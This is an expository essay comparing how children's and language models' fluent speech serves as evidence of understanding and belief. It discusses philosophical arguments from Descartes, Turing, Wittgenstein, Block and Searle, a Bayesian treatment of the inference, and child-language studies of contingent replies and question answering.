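# Fluent Speech as Evidence of Understanding and Belief in Children and Language Models

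## What fluency, understanding and belief are

When a young child talks fluently, adults usually conclude that she understands the words and believes what she is saying. These are separate conclusions, but in everyday life both are right so often that people seldom notice the difference. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers study both, and in recent years they have asked whether either is also justified for language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

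When a three-year-old says, "The ball is under the sofa," she has at least produced six English words in the right order, which she could do by echoing her father. To understand the sentence, she has to know which thing in the room is the sofa and that "under" puts the ball beneath it. She may also mean the sentence, that is, use it to tell someone where the ball is. A child who sings the same words to a tune, or speaks them for a doll in a game, can understand them without telling anybody anything. She may also believe the sentence, in which case she will look under the sofa if she wants the ball and be surprised if it isn't there. Meaning and believing usually go together, but a child who has hidden the ball in a cupboard and wants her brother to search elsewhere means the sentence without believing it, because she wants him to take it as a report.

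Fluency is producing well-formed, apt and connected language with ease. This definition does not depend on why or how the language is produced, so an echo, a recitation and a sincere report can all be fluent. Production is saying or writing words, and comprehension is responding correctly to the meaning of words one hears or reads. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on word learning gives examples of how researchers measure each. In a production task, the child names a picture, while in a comprehension task, researchers check whether she looks at the picture that matches a word. Infants' eye movements show the first traces of word recognition at about six months, but first spoken words tend to come around the first birthday. Young children continue to understand many more words than they can say, partly because speech is hard to articulate. A child's silence is therefore weak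 evidence that she does not understand. Whether her speech is good evidence that she does understand is a separate question.

### The two inferences

The first inference is from a speaker's fluent speech to their understanding of the words. It needs two premises. One is the observation that this child's talk is well-formed, apt and connected. The other is the generalisation that speakers like her seldom talk this way unless they understand the words.

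The second inference goes from the fact that a speaker understands a sentence and has said it to the conclusion that the speaker believes it. In this case, we observe that the child understands "The ball is under the sofa" and has said it. We then rely on the generalisation that, in circumstances like these, speakers seldom say a sentence they understand unless they think it is true. The philosopher Saul Kripke's disquotation principle is similar but more careful, because it includes conditions about sincerity and reflection.

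Both generalisations have to contain the word "seldom". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) lists among the typical effects of a belief that the believer will assert it when conditions favour sincerity. A listener has to infer in the other direction, from speech to belief, which is safe only if few other causes would have led the child to the same words. The child might instead have been pretending, joking, quoting, lying or trying to please. The first inference, from speech to understanding, has the same requirement. If children who had no idea what a sofa is also said "under the sofa" at the right moments, a listener could learn very little from the phrase about which children understood it.

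Because the generalisations have exceptions, both inferences are open to defeaters. A defeater is a fact that removes or weakens the support a piece of evidence would otherwise give. If the father learns that his daughter was reciting a line from a picture book, that undermines the first inference and also the second, which assumes that she understands. Learning instead that she was lying would undermine only the second inference and would strengthen the first, since a child who uses a sentence to send her brother to the wrong place must have some idea of what he will take it to mean.

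### Marks and degrees of word understanding

Word understanding is knowing what a word means well enough to apply it, respond to it and draw inferences with it. A child applies "sofa" when she calls the right piece of furniture a sofa. She responds to the word when she is told "go and sit on the sofa" and goes there. She draws an inference with it when she hears that her grandmother has bought a sofa and expects it to be something to sit on. Being able to explain a word is another sign of understanding it, but a demanding one. Most three-year-olds already say "of", and many adults who never misuse it would have trouble explaining what it means.

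A speaker can have some of these marks without the others. In *On the Structure of Lexical Competence*, the philosopher Marconi (1995) divides the ability to use words into two parts. Referential competence is knowledge of how words relate to things through perception, and covers naming an object and picking one out. Inferential competence is knowledge of how words relate to other words, such as knowing that a sofa is a piece of furniture.

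Clinical evidence gives the division some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* describes a stroke patient, reported by Heilman and colleagues in 1976, who could name 23 of 25 common objects on sight but could not do any task that required inference with words. In 2012, Kemmerer and colleagues found that 14 of 61 patients with lesions affecting language had kept their referential abilities better than their inferential ones. Neurologists more often see patients who name things badly but still reason well with the words. The entry cautions that most of the tests involve naming things from sight, so they may separate inference from visual naming but not from referential ability in general. Brain imaging has not settled the question either.

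Understanding also comes in degrees. A child may know that "gazelle" names an animal without knowing which animal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this example to illustrate partial meaning, an incomplete grasp of a word. The child can infer that a gazelle eats and breathes. She can point to the gazelle when the other pictures show a cup and a truck, but she may fail when the other picture shows a deer. Yet her sentence "I saw a gazelle at the zoo" sounds the same as it would from a zookeeper. So even where the first inference succeeds, a single fluent sentence supports the conclusion that the speaker has some understanding of the words, but doesn't show how much.

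### What constitutes understanding and what is evidence of it

A child can apply a word, respond to it and draw inferences with it. Understanding the word might consist in being able to do these things, or they might be signs of something further inside her. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) emphasize this distinction for computer systems in *Machine understanding*, and their central example is also useful for thinking about children.

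A thought experiment compares two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements and reads off the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air friction, which affected the measurements. An imaginary scientist, Dr Benchmark, holds that performance on the test is at least part of understanding, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Another, Dr Decode, treats the scores as indirect evidence of understanding and ranks EQUATION higher, because its internal structure captures how distance depends on time. The two scientists agree on the scores but disagree about what understanding is, so repeating the test would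 not resolve their disagreement.

On model-based accounts, which suit Dr Decode, understanding consists of having certain internal properties, such as representations or algorithms. These accounts easily explain what LOOK-UP lacks. They have more difficulty explaining which internal properties count, and dealing with properties that don't affect what the system does. As Chen and colleagues point out, people would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if that person kept misapplying it, even if researchers found the law encoded in the person's brain.

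Ability-based accounts define understanding by what a system can do. One line of thought, going back to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, holds that a person understands "bottle" when she can use it appropriately in different contexts. A defender of such an account need not favor LOOK-UP over EQUATION, despite LOOK-UP's better score, because EQUATION can return an answer for a time missing from the table and LOOK-UP cannot. (Philosophers had already used imaginary look-up tables to object to conversational tests of intelligence.) The difficulty for ability-based accounts is inferring a general ability from a finite run of successes, since nobody can test every case.

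Either account can also require a suitable causal history or certain experiences. Perhaps nobody understands "strawberry" without some contact with strawberries, direct or through other people. Chen and colleagues illustrate the role of experience with an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not experienced love, not that she misuses the word.

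For the three-year-old, the choice between the accounts makes little practical difference. Whether her sentence exercises the ability or comes from the inner state, one sentence is weak evidence of either. On both accounts, the sensible next step is to put the ball on top of the sofa and see whether her preposition changes, or to ask her to put a shoe under a chair she has never seen before. The accounts would lead to different conclusions about a speaker who performed superbly but whose internal workings were nothing like a child's.

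The results of such tests also need careful interpretation. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) draw on the distinction in cognitive science between performance, which is how a system does on a task, and competence, which is the underlying capacity. They treat performance as, at best, evidence of competence that can be overturned. A system can succeed by picking up a shallow regularity in the test, and it can fail because of a hindrance unrelated to the capacity. A shy or tired child who ignores the request about the shoe may still know what "under" means.

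### Accounts of belief

Belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. Most theorists tie it closely to action, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) write in *Belief* that someone who believes a claim is typically disposed to act as if it were true. The main accounts differ over what believing consists of. If a child believes that her ball is under the sofa, representationalists hold that she has a mental representation with that content, and that it plays the right part in her reasoning and action. Dispositionalists hold that her belief consists of being disposed to act, speak and react as if the ball were there. She would answer "under the sofa" if someone asked, reach there if she wanted the ball, and feel surprise if she didn't find it. How her mind produces this pattern is of secondary interest to dispositionalists. Interpretationists, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett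 and Donald Davidson, who developed different versions of the view, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them to it, and assuming it is rational, predicts its behaviour well enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of the last two views with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves throughout like anyone else. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even though nobody knows what goes on in his head.

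On all these accounts, speech is only one of several effects of a belief, and a belief may exist without any speech. Davidson thought that belief requires language, but Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe that most current theories allow beliefs in infants and animals. A one-year-old who sees the ball roll away and crawls to the sofa after it may well believe the ball is there, though she can't say so. Since beliefs also affect actions, a listener can check the second inference against what the speaker does. If the three-year-old says the ball is under the sofa but walks straight to the cupboard to fetch it, where she goes is better evidence of what she believes than what she said.

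### How language models learn to converse

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The network consists of simple computing units connected by adjustable numerical weights. Engineers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next, written P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁). After "The ball is under the", a well-trained network gives "sofa" a fair probability and "because" almost none. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The training text often runs to trillions of words. To write, the network adds a probable token to the text and predicts again. This stage of training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow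 instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further, typically on sample prompts with good replies and then on people's rankings of competing replies. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports a more elaborate recent procedure, in which the company first trained two models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens of text. It then trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, using worked examples followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet set criteria. Finally, it trained a single model to match the experts. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the first stage that such a system only predicts tokens. They call this the redescription fallacy, the error of treating a system's training goal as a full description of what the system does.

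A child learns from far less language than a language model does, and in a different setting. Frank (2026) reports in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three. DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens are about 800,000 times that upper figure, though a token is often less than a word. Children also become more efficient as they learn. In Frank's statistical model of the vocabularies of 1,841 children, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age raised to a power, κ. If each word heard always counted the same, κ would be 1, but the estimates for children run from 10.6 to 13.3. Small language models that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children stayed close to 1 on a comparable measure. The figures for children depend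 on parents' reports and on how well the statistical model fits them, so they describe the acceleration without establishing its cause. Caregivers also often accompany their words with gestures, shared attention and visible objects, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out, whereas a language model's first training is mainly on text and code. A three-year-old has usually heard "sofa" with a sofa in view, and "under" while somebody was reaching under something for a toy. A model trained on text alone has encountered both words only alongside other words. People formed the generalisation behind the first inference by living among speakers who learned as the child did, so it needs separate support before it covers the model.

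## Arguments for and against inferring understanding from fluent speech

Few people see a need to defend inferring understanding from fluent speech when the speaker is a child. Philosophers have defended the inference mostly while comparing people with animals and machines, and their reasons help to explain why a child's talk is usually good evidence that she understands what she says. The best-known objections describe imaginary speakers who converse perfectly and understand nothing. Such speakers could show that fluency and understanding are different, but fluency could still be good evidence of understanding, as smoke is of fire.

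### Apt replies

René Descartes gave an early version of the argument in Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637; English translation on IntraText). He imagines machines that look and act like people, and proposes two ways to tell them apart from people, one of which is their use of language. He allows that a machine could say words suited to what someone does to it, such as asking what a man wants to say when he touches it in one place, or crying out that it is hurt when he touches it in another. But he thinks no machine could arrange words in enough different ways to answer whatever people say to it, as even the least intelligent people can.

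Descartes's other test is whether a machine can act sensibly in all the situations of life. He argues that it would fail because reason is a "universal instrument" that people can use on any occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each thing it does. He considers it practically impossible for one machine to contain enough arrangements for everything that might happen to it. The same reasoning applies to conversation, since nobody can foresee everything that other people will say. On this view, apt replies are a sign of reason because nothing else could produce enough of them. Descartes based his premise about machines on the ones he knew, and language models have since made it doubtful.

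Descartes applies the test to animals too. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but cannot speak in a way that shows they understand what they say, while people born deaf who cannot speak invent signs to make themselves understood, so a voice is neither sufficient nor necessary for passing. He thinks the best parrot would do at least as well as the dullest child unless their souls were wholly different in kind, and he concludes that animals have no reason at all. This conclusion is much weaker than the argument from apt replies, because a creature may understand a good deal without being able to say it, as one-year-olds do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Descartes held that speech was both sufficient and necessary for attributing a mind, and Alan Turing in effect kept the claim that it was sufficient, at least for intelligence.

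In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician and computing pioneer Turing (1950) proposes a test that uses typed conversation. It starts from a game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He offers this as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, which he considers too unclear to answer directly.

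Turing later points out that examiners already use a one-candidate version of the game, the viva voce or oral examination, to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagines an examiner questioning a poet whose sonnet begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the poet answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the poet says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the poet replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

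A candidate who had memorised the sonnet, and even a good essay about it, would probably have no answer ready for the question about Christmas. Parents also test understanding with unexpected questions, though they don't think of it as an examination. If a girl says that her ball is under the sofa and her father asks whether it could be under the rug instead, he learns far more about what she understands from the answer "No, there'd be a bump" than from her original sentence.

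Turing was answering the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this would mean that one could be sure a machine thinks only by being that machine, and the same would go for other people. Instead of arguing about it, people normally adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". His reply is effective against anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't show that conversation is equally good evidence for every kind of speaker, because people know much more about one another than they learn from conversation. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, also separates two steps that Turing's test combines. The test measures the use of language, which is evidence of understanding language, and that understanding is evidence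 of intelligence.

### Understanding shown in use

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether understanding is something separate behind a person's use of words, whereas Descartes and Turing treat conversation as a sign of something else. In the first section of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953; fourth edition 2009), he describes a shopper who hands over a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", finds the word "red" on a colour chart, and counts to five, taking one apple of that colour for each number. Wittgenstein asks how the shopkeeper knows where to look up "red" and answers, as quoted in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (Hauptli, 2014), that "explanations come to an end somewhere". The shopkeeper shows that he understands the slip by what he does with it.

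Wittgenstein makes the point at more length in his remarks on reading (§§156–178), where he counts someone as reading if they turn written words into spoken ones, whether or not they understand them. Vinten (2013), in *§156*, quotes the Wittgenstein scholar Peter Hacker's explanation that the example of reading is meant to illuminate understanding, so it must not presuppose it. Vinten adds that in ordinary life people often connect reading with understanding, since someone who asks whether you can read German usually wants to know whether you understand it. But a singer who has learnt German pronunciation could read a German newspaper aloud beautifully with little idea of the news.

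Wittgenstein describes a pupil learning to read aloud. At first the pupil makes sounds in response to written words and is occasionally right by chance. An observer says the pupil is reading, but the teacher calls it an accident. Later the pupil gets word after word right, and the teacher says, "Now he can read!" Wittgenstein asks which word the pupil really read first, and suggests that the question has no clear sense here because the teacher was describing a change in the pupil's behaviour. A special feeling does not settle whether someone is reading either. A drugged person might have all the feelings of reading while looking at invented marks, and a practised reader might read a new text with the feeling of reciting something learnt by heart. The dissertation *Wittgenstein on Reading* (1985) interprets these passages as wholly negative, aimed at undermining explanations of what reading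 means in terms of mental states, experiences or brain functions.

This suggests that there need be no day on which a child first understood the word "sofa". Her parents judge her understanding from a pattern of uses in many circumstances, and talking is only part of that pattern. Even a long pattern can mislead them. Aeon's *Learning for Wittgenstein is a whole life undertaking* describes another pupil from Wittgenstein's examples, who learns to write the series 0, 2, 4, 6 correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, 1012 and thinks he is going on in the same way. Wittgenstein used the case to ask what makes one continuation the correct one.

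The British philosopher Michael Dummett argues in *The Philosophical Basis of Intuitionistic Logic* (1975) that nobody can communicate what others could not observe them to communicate. If part of what a speaker meant by a word made no difference to anything she did with it, children could never learn that part from her, and nobody could tell whether they had understood her. Understanding a word must therefore be something a speaker can show by using it, and two speakers who did and would do all the same things with a language could not differ in how they understood it. In a 1976 passage that Ned Block quotes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Dummett applies this view to nonhuman speakers. He holds that if a Martian or a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, people would have as much right to attribute implicit knowledge of the language to it as to a human being, however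 different its internal mechanisms were.

Dummett's condition demands far more than fluency. Using "sofa" includes fetching things from the sofa, correcting someone who calls the armchair a sofa, and taking back the claim that the ball is on the sofa when it turns out to be elsewhere. If Dummett is right, all of a child's use of a word determines whether she understands it. Her talk is only a sample of that use, so a listener who hears nothing else has to infer the rest.

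### Choosing between explanations

A listener who infers understanding from fluent speech is making an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the speech. If a child answers a series of new questions sensibly, the hypothesis that she understands them explains her answers easily, while the hypothesis that she is echoing her father explains them poorly. If she recites a rhyme, both hypotheses explain it well.

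Probability theory gives this comparison an exact form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(fluent | understands) / P(fluent | does not)

The prior odds are the odds that the child understands before the listener takes her speech into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(fluent | understands) is the probability that she would speak this fluently if she understood, and P(fluent | does not) is the probability if she did not. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. The formula follows from Bayes' theorem, P(understands | fluent) = P(fluent | understands) × P(understands) / P(fluent). Dividing this equation by the same equation for "does not understand" cancels P(fluent) and gives the formula above.

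Suppose the prior odds that a child understands what she is saying are even, 1 to 1, and that a child who understands would speak this fluently with probability 0.9. If a child who did not understand would do so with probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, the posterior odds are 9 to 1, and the probability that she understands rises from 50% to 90%. If a child who did not understand would do so with probability 0.8, perhaps because the sentences come from a picture book she has heard every night for a month, the ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, the posterior odds are 9 to 8, and the probability rises only to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but in general the strength of the evidence depends on how well she could speak this fluently without understanding, even if she sounds exactly the same in both cases.

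Follow-up questions can strengthen the evidence that a child understands. Suppose a child who understands gives an apt answer to each new question with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't understand does so with probability 0.5, through luck and stock phrases. Each apt answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, and five of them multiply the odds that the child understands by about 19. This multiplication is valid only if, whether or not the child understands, one apt answer doesn't make the next more likely. A child who had memorised the entire exchange would get all five answers right, so five apt answers would be no better than one at ruling out memorisation. To test for it, the questioner has to ask something outside that exchange.

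If fluent conversation simply were understanding, nobody could be fluent without understanding, and P(fluent | does not) would be exactly zero. One coherent example of a fluent speaker who understands nothing, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute that identity. To weaken fluency as evidence of understanding, an objector must show that the probability is substantial for the speakers in question. Real exceptions exist, including patients who talk fluently with little comprehension, but it matters just as much that they are rare.

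### A machine that looks up every reply

Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He describes a machine that has this capacity but, he says, has "the intelligence of a toaster". Programmers first list every conversation that a person could type within an hour and in which one party's contributions all make sense. To keep that party's replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each further reply from the interrogator, the machine keeps only the conversations that match everything so far, picks one and types its next sentence, until the hour is over. The programmers thought of all the machine's replies in advance, including any clever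 puns.

Block writes about intelligence, but his argument also applies to understanding words. He notes that a person who understands only English could memorise suitable responses in Chinese. He also says that a speaker could be intelligent without working internally as humans do. If Martians talked and lived like us but had different psychological mechanisms, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He objects to the look-up machine because its processing is so elementary.

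Critics have looked for something the machine couldn't do, such as answer a question about this week's news. Block replies that a person can be intelligent without knowing the news, and that the programmers could imitate a castaway who had heard none for twenty-five years. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour disqualifies it, not its internal processes. If that is correct, the machine is no counterexample to Dummett, since it would differ from a real speaker in how it uses language as well as in mechanism.

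The most obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that size doesn't matter because his opponents are defining intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible. This is a fair defence of his own claim, but it barely weakens the evidence that a real speaker's fluency provides. Suppose that an adult has only ten possible remarks at each of ten turns. A table with a reply for every course the conversation might take would need ten billion entries for the last turn alone, at least 250 times the number of words that a three-year-old has ever heard. Someone who hears a child keep up her side of an unfamiliar conversation therefore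 needn't take seriously the idea that she is looking up her replies.

Simple conversational tricks are a more serious alternative explanation for fluent speech. Block describes ELIZA, a 1966 program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by searching for keywords. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It swapped "you" and "I", and when it found no keyword it could return to something the user had said earlier. The program needed only about two hundred lines of code to fool people in short conversations, though it seldom fooled them for long if they set out to test it. Block suggests that a program combining such tricks with a modest store of replies might do as well in a conversational test as most people would. A child can also keep a short exchange going by repeating the end of each question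 or saying "yes" a lot. A few fitting replies are therefore weaker evidence of understanding than a long conversation in which the other person changes the subject and asks for reasons.

Another of Block's examples concerns evidence directly. Jones plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other, and an onlooker who sees his brilliant chess takes him for a genius. Block concludes that Jones's play is no evidence of his intelligence. That is true for someone who knows the method, because a Jones with no talent for chess would make the same moves. The onlooker had no reason to suspect the method, so he was reasonably impressed, though misled. Learning how Jones plays undermines the evidence from his play, but it is no reason to doubt the next grandmaster. Block accepts that people normally judge intelligence by what a system can do. His machine shows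 that fluent conversation is not the same as understanding, but it weakens the evidence only for speakers who might plausibly work in a similar way.

### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) drew a stronger conclusion from a different example. He was responding to programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant after his hamburger arrives burnt, a program could answer that he did not eat it, even though this was never stated. Supporters held that such a program literally understood the story.

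Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in, identifying each symbol only by its shape. The people outside call the incoming symbols stories and questions, and call what he hands back answers. With practice and good enough rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's and as good as his answers to questions in English, but he understands only the English. Since he has done everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

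According to the systems reply, the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on, and the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know that the Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to hamburgers.

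The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to rescue the reply. Paul and Patricia Churchland agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but they object to reasoning from the part to the whole, since no neuron in a person's brain understands English although the brain does. David Cole asks what would happen if someone outside wrote in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle. If running the program creates any understanding, Cole argues, it belongs to a distinct person with their own beliefs and memories, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about that person. This exposes a gap in Searle's answer but doesn't show that any such person exists, and the main reason to suppose one does is the fluency of the answers, which is the evidence in dispute. In *Understanding without Consciousness*,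 Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi concede the original case because the rule book contains no model of how meanings are related, but they argue that understanding doesn't require conscious experience and that a system with such a model could understand.

If Searle is right about the Chinese room, giving fluent answers is not the same as understanding. Critics objected that people know only from behaviour that others understand Chinese. Searle replies that his problem is what people attribute to one another when they attribute understanding, not how they know about it. But he, too, accepts the inference from behaviour when no rival explanation is known. He agrees that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute a mind to a robot whose behaviour nobody could tell from a human being's, as long as one knew nothing more about it. The reason for the attribution would disappear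 if one could explain the behaviour in another way, especially if one knew that the robot was running a formal program.

The remaining disagreement is over which explanations of a performance count as rivals to understanding. Rapaport points out that human brains work by firing neurons, and that almost everyone agrees this produces meaning. An account of the neurons in a girl's brain might explain every word she says without giving anyone a reason to doubt that she understands, because it would describe how her understanding works. The picture book and the copied chess moves are different, because they explain the performance without assuming that the speaker or player has the ability herself. Searle thinks a formal program is like the copied moves. Defenders of the systems reply think some programs might be like the neurons, and the Chinese Room alone doesn't settle which of them is right.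 The dispute matters little for children, since nobody suspects them of following a rule book in another language.

### The parrot that says "red"

Descartes used parrots to show that pronouncing words is not enough for understanding. Robert Brandom, building on the work of Wilfrid Sellars, imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red, as reliably as a person would. A child who says the same thing on the same occasions may also know what follows from it, for instance that the thing has a colour and isn't green. The parrot knows none of this, so for Brandom it responds to red things without having the concept of red. This distinction reflects his wider theory of meaning. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) outlines the theory, which holds that meaning rests on norms and on the roles that sentences play in inferences among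 language users, not on representations of the world.

The parrot example shows that a speaker can say the right word at the right moment without understanding it. Such a word can also be poor evidence of understanding, because simple training explains it just as well. A toddler who says "red" whenever her mother holds up the red block may have learnt little more than the parrot. But the parrot does not produce connected language, and the objection is much weaker against speakers who do. When a child says, "It's not mine, mine's red", she is already drawing a consequence from the word, and a listener who hears many such remarks has the kind of evidence that the parrot does not provide.

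Treating inference as the whole test of understanding raises two difficulties. A two-year-old draws few inferences from "red", so a strict standard would imply that she doesn't understand the word at all. It seems better to say that she has part of its meaning and will learn the rest. A speaker might also learn which sentences follow from which without being able to pick out anything red. This possibility comes up again in arguments about language models, including one about an octopus that has only ever intercepted messages. Marconi's distinction between referential and inferential competence suggests looking for both. A girl shows both if her father tells her that her new cup is the same colour as the fire engine and she fetches the red one from the cupboard.

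## Recordings of young children in conversation

Parents rarely test their children's understanding, but over weeks of ordinary talk a child has many chances to show that she hasn't understood. Researchers have recorded such talk in families' homes for decades, noting what the child and the adults were doing as well as what they said. Many of the transcripts are now in a public archive called CHILDES. A two-year-old who didn't follow a conversation could get by for a while by repeating what she heard, using stock phrases, or leaving the adult to make sense of whatever she said. A child shows signs of doing more than this when she adds something to the topic, gives the kind of answer that a question calls for, corrects a misunderstanding, or says things that match what she sees, wants or remembers.

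### Contingent replies

A contingent reply continues the topic of the previous turn and adds to it. When an adult told two-year-old Kathryn, "I'm gonna build a high house," she replied that she wanted to build one too. Her reply was contingent because it added a second builder. Earlier, at 21 months, she had only repeated "shirt off" when an adult said "Take your shirt off". Another child, Eric, once responded to "Alright, put the light on" with "cookie", which was off topic.

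Bloom, Rocissano and Hood (1976), in *Adult-Child Discourse*, sorted the talk of four children in this way. The children were all first-borns of college-educated parents in New York, and the researchers visited them at home for six to eight hours every few weeks. They analysed 400 consecutive utterances from each child at each of three stages of language development. Independent judges agreed with their sorting in 89% to 98% of cases. The table gives each category's average share of the utterances that came directly after an adult's.

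| Average age | Contingent | Imitation | Off topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 months | 31% | 25% | 44% |
| 25 months | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| 36 months | 73% | 3% | 24% |

At first, the contingent share was about 15% for a boy called Peter but 39% for Eric. The share includes some answers of "yes" and "no", which Bloom and colleagues distrusted because they often looked like a set response. Without these answers, the share still rises from about a quarter to about two-thirds. For comparison, over 90% of the replies were contingent in a published transcript of conversations in US President Gerald Ford's office, though an editor may have tidied the transcript.

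A contingent reply has to add something to what the adult said, so it can't be a mere echo, but the addition can be slight. When an adult talked about putting something on with a pin, Kathryn said "sharp". By about age two, the children more often kept part of the adult's sentence and changed the rest. When an adult told Eric that she hadn't brought the toy train "today", he asked about bringing it "tomorrow". Peter gave the researchers another reason to doubt that children were replaying adult sentences. He said, "I'm trying to get this cow in there," but when they asked him to repeat the sentence the next day, he managed only "Cow in here".

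Adults might have caused the increase by asking more questions, which invite contingent replies. Bloom and colleagues checked this by counting replies that built on the structure of the adult's sentence, as Eric's did. For Eric, Kathryn and Peter, the number of adult questions in the samples fell from 564 to 448 between the first stage and the last, while these replies rose from 90 to 289. Kathryn gave them after 4% of adult remarks that weren't questions at the first stage and after 31% at the last. The fourth child, Gia, heard many more questions as she got older, so prompting may explain more of the change in her case.

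### Answers of the right kind

"Where?" asks for a place and "who?" for a person, so a child who has noticed only that it is her turn to speak will often give the wrong kind of answer. In *Why Interaction Promotes Language Acquisition*, the linguist Eve Clark (2017) describes a child of three and a half who had seen two events acted out. An adult asked, "When did he jump the fence?" and the child pointed and said, "Right here!" The reply was fluent but answered "where" instead of "when". Children tend to master "what" and "where" questions first and "when" questions last. Because children make such mistakes, a series of answers of the right kind is informative about whether a child understands the questions.

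Such answers are common well before the age of three. In *Analysing Communicative Intent Coordination in Child-Caregiver Interactions*, Agrawal, Favre and Fourtassi (2024) began with recordings of 52 children aged 14, 20 and 32 months. Human coders had labelled the purpose of each utterance, such as asking a yes/no question or agreeing to a request. They had also judged, for about 4,000 changes of speaker, whether the reply was on topic. Agrawal and colleagues used these labels to train two computer models, which then coded about 345,000 changes of speaker in other English recordings of children aged 20 to 32 months.

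At 32 months, the children answered most yes/no questions with a yes or no. When a question used a word like "what" or "where", they gave the kind of information it asked for in the vast majority of cases, and these answers were nearly always on topic. The hand-coded and machine-coded recordings both showed this pattern. When children responded to a yes/no question with a statement instead, the statement was on topic in 60% of the hand-coded cases and 46% of the machine-coded ones. One child answered "got it?" with "too heavy", which is a better answer than "no" because it gives the reason. Another responded to "what color is that?" by asking where the other crayon was.

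The automatic coding makes errors, though not many more than people do. The model that coded purposes was right 72% of the time, while human coders agreed with one another 81% of the time. The other model, which coded whether a child's reply was on topic, scored 74% on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, and humans scored 82%. This model had only the words of the reply and the five turns before it, so it could not account for what the child was holding or looking at.

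A child may also produce a form before she can fit it into a conversation. Agrawal and colleagues found that children asked more questions with words like "what" and "where" between 20 and 32 months, but that these questions were often off topic and improved little. Bloom and colleagues had earlier found that, at about two, the four children they studied asked such questions when they brought up something new, but none that built on what an adult had just said. Counting question words alone would therefore overstate how well a two-year-old follows a conversation.

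### Things present, wanted and remembered

A child's reply can be on topic without matching her situation, so it matters whether it does. When an adult asked where the other sock was, Kathryn answered, "see my sitting on it", which anyone in the room could check. When an adult suggested sitting on the sofa to read, Gia headed for the orange chair and said that she would read there. Her words and movements indicated the same wish, which differed from the adult's.

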